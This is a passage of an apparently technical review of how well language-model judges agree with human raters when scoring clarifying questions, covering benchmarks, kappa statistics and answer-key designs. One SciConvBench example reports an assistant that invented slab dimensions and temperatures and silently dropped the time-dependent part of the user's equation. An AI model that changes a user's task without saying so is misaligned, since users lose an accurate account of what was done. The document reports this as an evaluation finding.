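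*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports a similar result for 20 ambiguous queries. Two of its authors independently wrote a question for each, and their questions named the same ambiguous item and the same options in different words. The two also labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.875. All four disagreements were among 20 clear queries in a category marked as hard, where they agreed on only 80 percent of the labels.

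Human labels are therefore more reliable for testing whether a judge recognises the missing detail, or an acceptable question, than for testing whether it picks the best question.

### Why a judge can match the average better than people match each other

Each person's rating reflects both a view that other raters share and the person's own taste, mistakes and guesses about the user. Averaging many ratings cancels much of the personal part, so a judge can match the average more easily than any one person's scores.

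Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that their judge's correlation with the average rating of 16 managers was 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. Part of this gap exists because the judge was compared with an average, which gave it an advantage, while the managers were compared one to one.

A simple calculation gives a fairer comparison. If each manager's score is the shared view plus independent noise, and two managers correlate at *r*, then one manager's correlation with the average of *n* others is

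*r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))*.

With *r* = 0.158 and *n* = 15, the result is about 0.34. The judge's 0.715 is still roughly twice that, rather than the four and a half times that the published figures might suggest.

Both figures come from a small sample. Each manager rated ten pieces of advice on four criteria, giving 40 scores, and the four scores for the same piece of advice are unlikely to be independent. The managers also gave high marks, so there was little variation in the scores on which two managers could agree. The study concerns business advice, so it supports the general point about averages but not any particular level of agreement on clarifying questions.

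In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compare the judge and a held-out human rater with the same average of two other raters, so that neither has an unfair advantage. They tested 42 judges on material in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but the judges' agreement with people was only 58 to 66 percent of the human level. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer, which gives some reason to expect better agreement when a judge of clarifying questions has an answer key.

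Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for human labels, and asking one judge repeatedly adds little. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used judges to predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something, and collected 16 votes per test from each judge. The intraclass correlation among a judge's votes was 0.34 to 0.51, so 16 votes carried only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

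### Testing whether a judge can replace a human rater

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge behaves like another human rater. Three experts marked each of 1,994 machine-written answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing it with a known correct answer, and then 54 models did the same.

A model first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, which 36 achieved. Han and colleagues then calculated each model's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with one another, which averaged 0.801:

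*z = (model's average κ − average κ among humans) / standard deviation of κ among humans*.

A model is called human-like if *z* is between −1 and 1. Twenty-three models met that standard, and four more scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts unusually well. GPT-4o passed the correlation test at 0.818 but failed this one, with a kappa of 0.728 and a *z* of −1.55.

The second test is fragile because its standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair among the three experts. If those numbers were close together, a good judge could fail over a small difference from the human average. The published scores also fit a human average of about 0.78 better than 0.801, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a *z* of −0.04. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which model is in the group, but their formula for that average uses only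 pairs of humans.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with each rater in turn. It leaves out one rater and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that rater better matches the remaining raters. Suppose three raters label Question A, "Are these day-first or month-first?", as on target, on target and off target, and the judge labels it on target. With the third rater left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge wins. With the first rater left out, the judge and the first rater each match one of the remaining two, and the tie counts as a win for both.

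The method needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items. It excludes each rater in turn and uses a statistical test to check whether the judge does as well as the excluded rater. The test includes an allowance for the cost of human labour, from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues used to support language-model judging. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68 percent of the time, and the experts matched one another 66 percent of the time. Failing this test therefore does not show that a judge is worse than a person. When raters disagree often, the comparisons are noisy and rarely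 provide enough evidence for a judge to pass.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's label and recalculate the chance-corrected agreement. By default, a judge passes if the evidence shows that this swap increases disagreement by less than 10 percent. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

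Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

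None of the three studies includes clarifying questions, but Omar and colleagues' advice helps decide which human labels to use for them. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. Rao and Daumé's experts had an agreement of 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. If a new panel of three raters reached 0.58, a judge would pass only if agreement stayed at about 0.54 or higher when it replaced one of them.

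## Scoring a question against a known missing detail

Evaluators can rate a clarifying question with much less guesswork if they first delete or alter one detail in a complete request and keep a record of the change as the answer key.

In the date example, the complete request might read "Convert this column to YYYY-MM-DD. The dates are day-first." The evaluator deletes the second sentence and gives the first to the system under test, which replies with a question. The judge receives the short request, the full request and the question, and decides whether the question asks for the deleted fact. Question A ("Are these day-first or month-first?") does, while Question B, about the new column's name and position, does not.

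An evaluator can also keep the sentence but make it ambiguous ("The dates are in the usual order") or contradictory ("The dates are day-first, so 03/04/2025 is 4 March"). A good question about the contradictory version would ask which half of the sentence is right.

### HumanEvalComm and its GPT-3.5 judge

Wu and Fard made all three kinds of change by hand to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard test of code writing. One problem is to write a function that returns a list with every element "incremented by 1". The incomplete version stops at "incremented" and drops the worked examples. The ambiguous version reads "incremented by a number". The inconsistent version keeps "by 1" but changes the examples, so that the list 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 4, 5. They also combined two kinds of change in some problems, for a total of 762 altered problems. The changes took one software engineer about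 100 hours, and review and discussion with a second engineer took another 30.

The judge was GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those in use now. It had the answer key, and in a single response it both scored each reply from 1 to 3 and wrote the user's answers to the questions. A score of 3 was for questions that recover the changed requirement.

A published example shows the risk in combining those jobs. The original problem is to count how many times one string occurs inside another, including overlapping occurrences, and the altered version leaves out the overlap requirement. DeepSeek Coder, a small open model, asked what to return if the string did not occur, what to do if it was empty, and whether there were "any specific constraints or requirements". None of these questions mentions overlap, and the last is a catch-all like Question C ("Could you give more details?"). The judge rated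 the reply good and supplied the missing requirement when it answered the catch-all.

Wu and Fard present this as a success, but a real user might have answered that there were no other constraints. The program that followed, as printed in the paper, skips overlapping matches, although they report that it passed every test.

Six graduate students, each with at least two years of professional software experience, checked the automatic scores. Two students rated each reply without knowing which system wrote it, covering 60 replies from each of six systems. For every system, the automatic estimate of how often replies asked a question was within 10 percentage points of the students' estimate. The judge gave the top quality label more often than the students did, especially for three of the open models. The study also reports kappas of 0.72 to 0.96, but these measure agreement between students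 on the quality of the judge's *answers*, so they do not show how well it scored questions.

The full results suggest that the error could be large. CodeQwen1.5 Chat, another small open model, replied without code less than 5 percent of the time, yet the judge labelled 41.7 percent of its replies good. So at least 37 percent of its replies contained code and still got the top label. Few of these can also have included a question, because the students' count of questions from this model was within 3 points of the automatic count.

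### A yes-or-no label in place of the scale

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, trained a coding model to ask for clarification and changed how they scored it. GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, first decides whether the reply asks a question and, only if it does, labels the question good or not good. A good question is relevant and helps resolve the problem's ambiguity or incompleteness. The team also reworded some of the HumanEvalComm problems because the original changes had not always left anything to ask about.

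Four systems appear in both studies.

| System | Replies that ask, 2024 | Replies that ask, 2025 | Labelled good, 2024 | Labelled good, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 10.2% | 4.4% | 37.6% | 3.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 4.8% | 0% | 41.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 37.9% | 28.3% | 58.7% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 30.8% | 24.1% | 61.4% | 21.3% |

The share of replies containing a question fell by 5 to 10 points, while the share labelled good fell by 34 to 42. The judge, the label and some of the problems all changed between the studies, so the table does not show which change caused the fall in good labels. But the new first step probably accounts for much of it, since a reply with no question can no longer be labelled good.

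The new label separates systems mainly by how often they ask. Wu and colleagues describe the good-question rate as a share of clarifying questions, but their figures fit a share of all replies. On the 164 ambiguous problems, their trained model's rate of 49.39 percent equals 81 of the 164 replies. Dividing the good-question rate by the rate of asking gives the share of questions that passed, which is between 82 and 90 percent for every system that asked any. Either nearly all the questions were good or GPT-4o mini was lenient, and only human labels could show which.

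A yes-or-no label also cannot show that a question recovers only half of what is missing. If a request has several gaps, an evaluator needs to score each gap separately.

### SciConvBench: several gaps in one request

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an answer key to 1,142 requests in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. About half the requests lack information, and the rest contain contradictions. Each request has one to ten planted issues and was reviewed by experts who had not written the altered version.

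The system under test may ask one question per turn and must write a final specification of the task after at most 11 turns. A simulated user answers from the complete request, or tells the system to make a reasonable assumption if the answer isn't there. The judge, normally Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the conversation, the final specification and the list of planted issues.

Two of its scores concern the questions themselves:

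*clarification recall = planted issues the system raised / all planted issues*

*clarification precision = questions aimed at a planted issue / all questions asked*

Suppose the date request lacks both the date order and the rule for choosing between duplicate rows. A system that asks Questions A and B has a precision and recall of one half. If it asks only Question A, precision rises to 1 and recall stays at one half.

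Precision and recall can differ widely. On requests about differential equations that had missing information, every question Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked targeted a planted issue, but together they covered only 18.4 percent of the issues. GPT-5.2 had lower precision (75 percent) but higher recall (66.4 percent).

Two further scores mark the whole case as pass or fail. A case passes *final resolution* if the final specification settles every planted issue. To pass *conversation-grounded resolution*, the system must also have raised every planted issue with the user, by a question or an explicit warning, before it wrote the specification. In the benchmark's main results, a case passes either test only if the specification also preserves what the user wanted to do.

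A system can pass the first test and fail the second by guessing correctly. In one case, a request about an L-shaped structure did not make clear which edges were fixed in place. The assistant asked about the direction of gravity and the layout of the mesh, then chose the right edges without mentioning them. Across five systems, the final resolution rate exceeded the grounded rate by an average of 8.2 points when information was missing and 14.7 points when the request contradicted itself.

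### How the judges compared with an expert

One expert with graduate training in computational science labelled 80 of the conversations, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Half the cases lacked information and half contained contradictions, with equal numbers from each field. The expert used the same criteria and list of planted issues as the judges, without seeing their scores.

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
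|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification recall (Spearman) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Clarification precision (Spearman) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Final resolution | 87.5%, κ 0.64 | 87.5%, κ 0.70 | 87.5%, κ 0.66 |
| Conversation-grounded resolution | 71.2%, κ 0.47 | 71.2%, κ 0.47 | 76.2%, κ 0.55 |
| Explicit warning of a contradiction (40 cases) | 50.0%, κ 0.17 | 52.5%, κ 0.19 | 45.0%, κ 0.14 |
| User's intent preserved | 66.2%, κ 0.09 | 51.2%, κ 0.05 | 67.5%, κ 0.09 |

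All three judges came close to the expert on recall and precision. The sample deliberately mixed successes with several kinds of failure, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the average errors were also small, between 0.02 and 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Agreement on the pass-or-fail scores was lower, particularly for grounded resolution. Gemini matched the expert on 70 of 80 cases for final resolution and 57 of 80 for grounded resolution. The 95 percent intervals for kappa were 0.40 to 0.83 for final resolution and 0.31 to 0.63 for grounded resolution, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

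Part of the gap follows from the definitions. The judge scores final resolution by comparing one document with the key. For grounded resolution, it must also check the conversation for every planted issue, and a single issue can decide the verdict. If the expert finds that the system raised all five planted issues and the judge finds only four, their recall scores are 1.0 and 0.8, but the expert passes the case and the judge fails it. Gemini's average recall error of 0.06 totals nearly 5 over the 80 cases, enough for many such reversals.

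The disagreements also ran in one direction. Gemini and the expert disagreed on 23 cases. If those had split evenly, with each side passing about as many cases as the other, kappa would have been at most about 0.43. It reaches 0.47 only if one side passed all 23 and the other failed them all. This split fits the published figures:

| | Stricter side passes | Stricter side fails |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient side passes | 29 | 23 |
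| More lenient side fails | 0 | 28 |

The more lenient side passes 52 of 80 cases (65 percent) and the stricter side 29 (36.25 percent). Expected agreement is therefore 0.65 × 0.3625 + 0.35 × 0.6375 = 0.459, and kappa is (0.7125 − 0.459) / (1 − 0.459) = 0.47.

Gemini was probably the stricter side. Somasekharan and colleagues aimed for a sample with 24 cases that an automatic judge had already labelled as grounded, and 24 is much closer to 29 than to 52. GPT-5.2 has the same published figures, so its 23 disagreements also ran in one direction, as did at least 18 of Claude's 19.

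In one case, a user asked the assistant to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes that no energy is lost, to a hydraulic jump, where water loses a lot of energy. The assistant pointed out the conflict and asked how to account for the loss. The expert and Claude gave the response full recall. GPT-5.2 read it more strictly and gave it a recall of 0, apparently because the assistant also asked whether the channel bed was level, which was unrelated to the contradiction.

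The paper attributes the systematic differences between judge and expert to ambiguous criteria on "a small number of cases", but 23 of 80 is more than a quarter. The benchmark overstates how often systems fill gaps without telling the user if the judges are too strict, but it may not if the expert was too lenient, and one rater is too few to determine which is the case. The recall and precision scores are better supported and measure the quality of the questions more directly. A program could work out the pass-or-fail verdict from the judge's label for each issue, which would let evaluators see which issue caused a failure.

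The low agreement on explicit warnings shows that a key does not make up for a loosely defined criterion. In one case, the assistant wrote that the description specified one type of element and the input file another, and asked which to use. The expert counted this as an explicit warning of a contradiction. Claude did not, though it agreed with the expert on everything else in that case.

### Detecting that a system asked is easier

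The students who checked HumanEvalComm roughly matched the automatic count of questions, even where they disagreed with the judge about quality. Riedler and colleagues found similarly high agreement for their judge of replies to image questions. It agreed with each annotator 90 to 91 percent of the time, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.93. If the judge gave yes ratings about as often as the annotators did, its kappa with each annotator was about 0.77 to 0.79.

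That is well above the 0.47 to 0.55 for grounded resolution, even though the judge was a small open model and the SciConvBench judges were leading commercial ones. The samples are too different to show how much harder grounded resolution is to judge, but it makes sense that it would be harder, because a judge that only has to recognise a request for clarification can work from the user's question and the reply, without a key.

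The judge did not receive the image either. If a user asks "What is the man holding?" about a picture of two men, and the system replies "Do you mean the man in the red hat?", the judge would probably count the reply as a clarification even if neither man wore a hat.

Riedler and colleagues also use human labels, which mark whether each question about an image is ambiguous, to check whether the system asked for clarification at the right time. The labels don't specify what is unclear, so they can't be used to check whether the system asked about the right thing.

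In the same study, the judge matched annotators 89 to 90 percent of the time on a second set of 100 replies. They were judging whether each reply gave answers for several possible people or objects, so the result is not evidence about clarifying questions.

### What an answer key misses

An answer key records only the gaps its makers planted, but a request can have others. In one SciConvBench case, the planted issue is a contradiction between the user's request to "solve the steady 1D heat conduction in a slab" and the equation the user supplies, which is for temperatures that change over time. The assistant asks for the length of the slab and the temperature at each end.

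Calculating temperatures in degrees requires all three values, and the request contains none of them. The supposedly complete version evidently lacked them too, because the simulated user told the assistant each time to make a reasonable assumption. The assistant then made up a length of 1 metre and temperatures of 100 and 25 degrees Celsius, and dropped the time-dependent part of the equation without saying so.

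The assistant failed by missing the contradiction, and its recall of 0 correctly reflects that. But its precision is also 0, the same score it would have received for asking what colour to make the graph. Precision therefore does not distinguish pointless questions from sensible ones that the evaluators did not anticipate.

Recall avoids this problem because extra questions lower it only if they use up the available turns. An evaluator who needs precision can have a person review a sample of the questions that missed the key. *Asking What Matters* has a separate category for questions that neither version of the request can answer. Such a category helps find questions for that sample but doesn't sort them, since a question about the slab's length and Question B would both fall into it.

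The rest of the problem may also reveal the missing detail. In the HumanEvalComm problem about adding to each number in a list, the ambiguous version says "incremented by a number" but keeps an example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, so a careful reader can work out that the number is 1. If a system writes the correct program without asking a question, the benchmark counts its reply as a failure to communicate, even though the system did what the user wanted.

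Wu and Fard recognised that deleting "descendingly" from a sorting problem may leave examples that show the order, so they often inserted a wrong alternative instead, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". They also tried having a language model make the changes, but one of its edits turned "a positive floating point number" into "a number", which left nothing a programmer would need to ask. Wu and colleagues later used Gemini to alter problems on a much larger scale, producing nearly 30,000 examples for training rather than testing.

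Pilot runs can catch false gaps before a benchmark is released. Somasekharan and colleagues removed cases that were too trivial or too underdetermined, and cases that every system they tried solved equally well. The remaining cases distinguish systems better, but scores on them no longer reflect how systems would do on a typical mix of requests.

An answer key also requires a complete version of the request. Evaluators can write a complete version of a textbook problem, but a real user's message rarely comes with one that shows what the user left out.

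## Rating questions with a rubric when the missing detail is unknown

When no one has recorded which detail a user left out, a judge can still tell whether a question is clear and on topic, but it has to guess whether the question is about that missing detail.

A judge without an answer key can at best estimate how much a question would help a typical person who sends the query. This is slightly different from what a score based on the key measures. ClariQ, a collection of search queries with human-written clarifying questions, includes the query "Tell me about defender". One user who sent it wanted the Land Rover Defender. A human-written question asks about a television series called Defender, and a question written by GPT-4 offers a choice of legal, sports and cybersecurity defenders. Neither mentions the car, so a judge who knew the user wanted it would have little reason to prefer either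 question. A judge who didn't know could reasonably prefer the GPT-4 question because it covers three readings instead of one.

### AGENT-CQ's seven criteria

Siro and colleagues published the journal version of their AGENT-CQ study in June 2026. For 50 ClariQ queries, they compared 500 questions from each of five sources: people, Llama 3.1 8B and three GPT-4 setups. GPT-Baseline used a plain prompt, GPT-Facet asked about aspects of the query that another model had listed, and GPT-Temp repeated the prompt at different temperatures (temperature controls how varied a model's output is).

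The judge scores each question from 1 to 10 on seven criteria. The last column below applies them to Question B from the date example, which asks about the new column's name, position and backup but not about the order of day and month.

| Criterion | What the judge rates | What Question B deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Whether the question seeks information needed to resolve the ambiguity | Low |
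| On-topic | Whether it stays on the subject of the query | High |
| Specificity | Whether it focuses on particular aspects of the query | High |
| Usefulness | How much the answer would improve the final response | Low |
| Clarity | Whether it is well formed and easy to understand | Fairly high |
| Complexity | Whether it adds unnecessary technical terms or assumptions (lower is better) | Low to middling |
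| Overall quality | All of the above together | Depends on how the judge weighs them |

Siro and colleagues define the terms carefully, stating that a question can be on topic and clear but still score low on usefulness, which is how Question B should be rated.

Three copies of GPT-4o act as the judge, and the final score is their average score. One copy is prompted to behave like a strict crowd worker, one like a typical worker and one like a lenient worker. The copies also run at different temperatures, though the paper gives two different sets of values.

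GPT-Temp averaged 8.4 for usefulness, and the human-written questions averaged 4.2. Some of GPT-Temp's lead may come from selecting questions on criteria very close to those the judge used. GPT-Temp produced 30 questions per query, and a model kept the ten that scored best for relevance and potential to clarify. GPT-Baseline did not have this advantage, because it produced only ten questions per query and all of them were kept.

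### Why copies of one model agree

The intraclass correlations among the three personas ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the criterion and the source of the questions. The weighted kappas were lower, from 0.66 to 0.90. Most of this gap would be expected if the intraclass correlations measure the reliability of the three personas' average score and the kappas measure agreement between pairs. When the scores of two personas correlate at *r*, the average of three has a reliability of 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*). An *r* of 0.87 gives 0.95, and where the kappa was 0.87, the reported intraclass correlation was 0.95 or 0.96. Siro and colleagues do not specify which form of the intraclass correlation they used, so the kappas are the safer guide to how closely two personas agree.

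Either way, these figures do not show that the personas agree with people. Suppose the strict persona scores Question A ("Are these day-first or month-first?") 5 and Question B 7, the typical persona scores them 6 and 8, and the lenient persona scores them 7 and 9. All three personas are wrong, even though they agree that B is two points better.

The three copies can make the same mistake because they are the same model. Telling the model to be lenient raises the scores but gives it no new information about the dates. Changing the temperature adds random variation. Averaging the scores reduces that variation but cannot remove an error that all three copies share.

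In another part of the study, Siro and colleagues had a model answer human-written clarifying questions in the user's place, then asked crowd workers and the GPT-4o judges to compare its answers with human ones. Three workers assessed each of the 100 pairs and could declare a tie. For the judges, the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

| Quality compared | Agreement between judges and workers | Agreement among workers | Agreement among judges (Fleiss' kappa) |
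|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 75% | 79% | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 73% | 86% | 0.68 |
| Usefulness | 68% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Naturalness | 53% | 89% | 0.81 |

The judges and the workers each agreed most among themselves about naturalness, but the two groups agreed least with each other about it. Based on the judges' kappas alone, naturalness would have seemed to be their most reliable rating.

Ties explain some of the gap. The workers rated 34 percent of pairs equally natural and the judges rated only 7 percent equal, so the two groups could have agreed on at most about 73 percent of pairs. Their actual agreement was 20 points lower. The comparison covers answers to clarifying questions, but the same problem could arise in rating the questions themselves.

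Judges built on models from different companies are less alike, but getting them to agree still does not bring them closer to human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges from three providers to score summaries, medical answers and chat replies. They had a model rewrite the parts of each rubric that the judges disagreed about most. The judges agreed with one another more after these rewrites than after rewrites of arbitrary parts. Their agreement with human raters was slightly lower on all three datasets, although the differences were small enough to be chance.

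### What the crowd workers ranked

Siro and colleagues compared their judge with people on clarifying questions, but the people did a different task. Thirty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, ranked sets of five questions from most to least helpful. Each set had one question from each source, shown in random order with the query. Three workers ranked each of the 200 sets, for a total of 1,000 questions.

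No worker used the rubric or gave a mark out of ten, so the rankings cannot show whether the judge's specificity scores match human views of specificity, or whether people would also think a question marked 8 is good.

The researchers ranked the five sources by the judge's scores for overall quality. GPT-Temp came first and the human-written questions came last in both this ranking and the workers' ranking. The workers gave the human-written questions an average rank of about 4 out of 5.

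This is a match between two rankings of five systems. A random ordering would have the same first and last places one time in 20, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it is a much weaker result than agreement on 1,000 questions would be. The personas also disagreed about the order: the strict one put GPT-Facet first, and the lenient one put Llama second, above both GPT-Facet and GPT-Baseline. Siro and colleagues take this as a reason to combine several judges. Judges with high intraclass correlations can therefore still disagree about which system is best.

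The researchers could run a much stronger test with these data by comparing the judge's order with each worker's order, and the workers' orders with one another, in each of the 200 sets. The paper reports neither comparison for the questions.

Siro and colleagues reasonably argue that the workers' low ranking of the human-written questions helps answer the objection that GPT-4o simply favours text from its own family of models. But the judge and the workers may both have been responding to the form of the questions. About 73 percent of GPT-Temp's questions offered a choice of answers, compared with 10 percent of the human-written ones, most of which called for a yes or no. When the user's intent is unknown, a list of options looks like the safer question and often is.

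### A case where the judge may have lacked the rule

The researchers also applied the rubric to ShARC, a dataset of questions about official rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The right clarifying question depends on the rule. In 87 percent of cases, the human-written question is about whether the user meets an eligibility condition.

Siro and colleagues removed the rule text before asking models to write questions. As they describe it, the judge's prompt contains only the query and the question. The human-written questions averaged 6.81 for clarification and 6.92 for usefulness, while the questions GPT-5.1 wrote with the GPT-Temp method averaged 8.99 and 9.15.

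A human-written question could get a low score because it was poor or because the judge could not see why it was good. Suppose a user asks whether they can get a heating grant, and the rule limits the grant to people over 60. "Are you over 60?" asks for the detail that decides the answer. It may look like an arbitrary guess to a judge that doesn't have the rule, while a question about which grant the user means and what kind of home they have may look more thorough.

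The complexity scores are consistent with this explanation. The human-written questions received 4.00 and GPT-5.1's received 3.97, although GPT-5.1's were more than twice as long and had a much higher reading grade level. The complexity criterion penalises assumptions that were not in the query, and a condition taken from the rule would look like an assumption to a judge that had not seen the rule. No people rated the ShARC questions, so the right explanation cannot be determined from this study. Giving the judge the rule text and scoring the same questions again would be a simple way to find out.

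### Whether the judge scores seven things or one

A rubric is useful for diagnosis only if the scores on its criteria can vary separately. On the ClariQ questions, the Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.90 for usefulness, 0.87 for clarification, 0.85 for clarity, 0.81 for on-topicness and 0.73 for specificity, but only 0.08 for complexity.

Siro and colleagues conclude that usefulness, clarification and clarity are central to how good a question seems. But GPT-4o gave the overall score with access to its ratings on the other six criteria, so the scoring procedure partly produces the correlations between those ratings and the overall score. The correlations describe how GPT-4o combines its own ratings and are not evidence of what users value.

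The correlations also limit how independent the criteria can be. If two scores correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, they must correlate with each other by at least

*ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))*.

The correlation between usefulness (0.90) and clarity (0.85) must be at least 0.54, and it is probably higher, since 0.54 is the extreme case. Yet the rubric defines clarity by a question's wording and usefulness by the value of its answer. Question B is clear but nearly useless, and a useful question can be badly worded, such as "Day is first or the month which in these?"

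Two things could produce such a strong link. The judge may form a general impression of a question and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Or questions that are good on one criterion may also tend to be good on others. The second explanation is plausible because the sample mixes a source that scored high on most criteria (GPT-Temp) with one that scored low on most of them (people). Calculating correlations within each source would remove the effect of this mixing.

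A more direct test would change one property at a time. An evaluator could scramble the wording of Question A and check that its clarity score falls while its clarification score stays the same. The evaluator could then replace Question A with a fluent question about the column name and check for the reverse.

Complexity is the exception, as its correlation with overall quality is near zero. The judge evidently scores it separately from the other criteria. But higher complexity is supposed to be worse, so a judge that counted it against a question's overall quality would tend to produce a negative correlation. GPT-Facet averaged 3.5 for complexity, compared with 1.9 for both GPT-Temp and people, and still often came second on the other criteria. A developer who used only the overall score would have little reason to make questions simpler.

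### A direct comparison on Bing's clarification panes

*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) compares model and human ratings of the same items on the same scales, which AGENT-CQ does not do. It uses MIMICS-Duo, a dataset of 306 Bing queries and 1,034 clarification panes. A pane is a multiple-choice question shown with the search results, with two to five options to click. Crowd workers had already rated the panes, and the majority vote of three workers served as the human label.

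GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Cohere's Command R+ and the small open model Mistral 7B were given the same guidelines as the workers and produced five ratings, each from 1 to 5. For *preference*, the model was given all the panes for a query and rated them relative to one another. For the other four, it was given one pane at a time and rated the pane's overall quality, *coverage* of the query's possible meanings, *diversity* (whether the options avoid repeating one another) and *option order* (whether the most important options come first).

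The table gives quadratically weighted kappa with the human labels. In each cell, the first figure is for instructions alone and the second is for instructions plus examples of how workers had rated other panes.

| Rating | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Command R+ | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.02 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Overall quality | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
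| Coverage | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| Diversity | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Option order | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The best result on any rating is 0.38, well below the 0.7 that Tavakoli and Zamani treat as the minimum for acceptable labels. Examples usually helped GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but they made GPT-4o slightly worse at judging option order.

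The human labels were heavily skewed, which affects the agreement statistics. The workers gave 564 of the 1,034 panes a 4 for overall quality and only four panes a 1. Command R+, when given examples, marked 812 panes as 4, 220 as 3 and two as 2. It matched the human grade 52 percent of the time, the highest rate of the four models, but its kappa was only 0.14. GPT-4o used the whole scale and matched 32 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. A rule that gave every pane a 4 would have matched 55 percent of the time, with a smaller average error than any of the models but a kappa of 0.

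GPT-4o was also harsher than the workers. With examples, its average grade for overall quality was 3.25, while theirs was 3.95. Raising its grades to match their average would remove only a little of the disagreement, because the Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by a constant difference in grades, was only 0.31.

Tavakoli and Zamani report that the models had particular trouble with neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4. In their published counts, GPT-4o disagreed with the workers about overall quality 700 times, by one grade in 426 cases and by two or more in 274. It gave a 2, or "bad", to 140 panes that the workers had called good. Merging neighbouring grades would therefore leave many disagreements.

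The researchers also varied the temperature and the wording of the prompt. They measured how far each model's grades spread, as a standard deviation.

| Model | Spread in coverage grades across temperatures | Spread in coverage grades across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Command R+ | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Changes to the prompt, such as rephrasing or shortening the instructions and reordering the examples, moved Claude 3 Haiku's grades almost three times as much as changes in temperature did. An evaluator comparing two systems should keep the judge's prompt fixed, since new wording alone could shift the scores.

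The small effect of temperature is also relevant to the personas in AGENT-CQ. Claude 3 Haiku's grades for option order had a spread of only 0.13 across temperatures, so three copies at different settings would have agreed closely with each other, but their kappa with human raters would have been about 0.05. Tavakoli and Zamani use differences between the four models, along with the models' stated confidence, to choose which labels a person should review.

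### A pilot study with one annotator

Zhao and colleagues reported a much higher figure for their judge of supply-chain dialogues. Its completeness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with those given by one author. With 50 dialogues, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The judge had a much easier task, however, because it received the full request, which listed the products, sites and dates the user had in mind. It took off one point for each clear omission, which is close to counting items against an answer key. The human rater was an author who knew the rubric thoroughly, and outside raters might have read it differently. A correlation also would not show whether the judge's marks were consistently generous.

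Zhao and colleagues call the pilot preliminary and recommend using several trained annotators and checking every criterion. Of their criteria, relevance comes closest to measuring whether a question is on target. They define it as whether a question targets the actual source of confusion. No human ratings of relevance exist to compare with the judge's.

### Why the results differ

GPT-4o seems to agree well with human raters in AGENT-CQ but poorly in the study of Bing panes. Most of this difference can be explained by the designs of the studies, but not by the age of the model, since both used GPT-4o.

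| Study | What the judge received | What people did | Reported match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siro and colleagues | Query and question | Ranked five questions by helpfulness | Same first and last of five sources |
| Tavakoli and Zamani (GPT-4o) | Query and pane | Gave the same five ratings | Weighted kappa of 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Dialogue and full request | One author scored completeness | Correlation of 0.87 |
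| Somasekharan and colleagues | Conversation and planted issues | One expert scored the same measures | Correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 for recall and precision |
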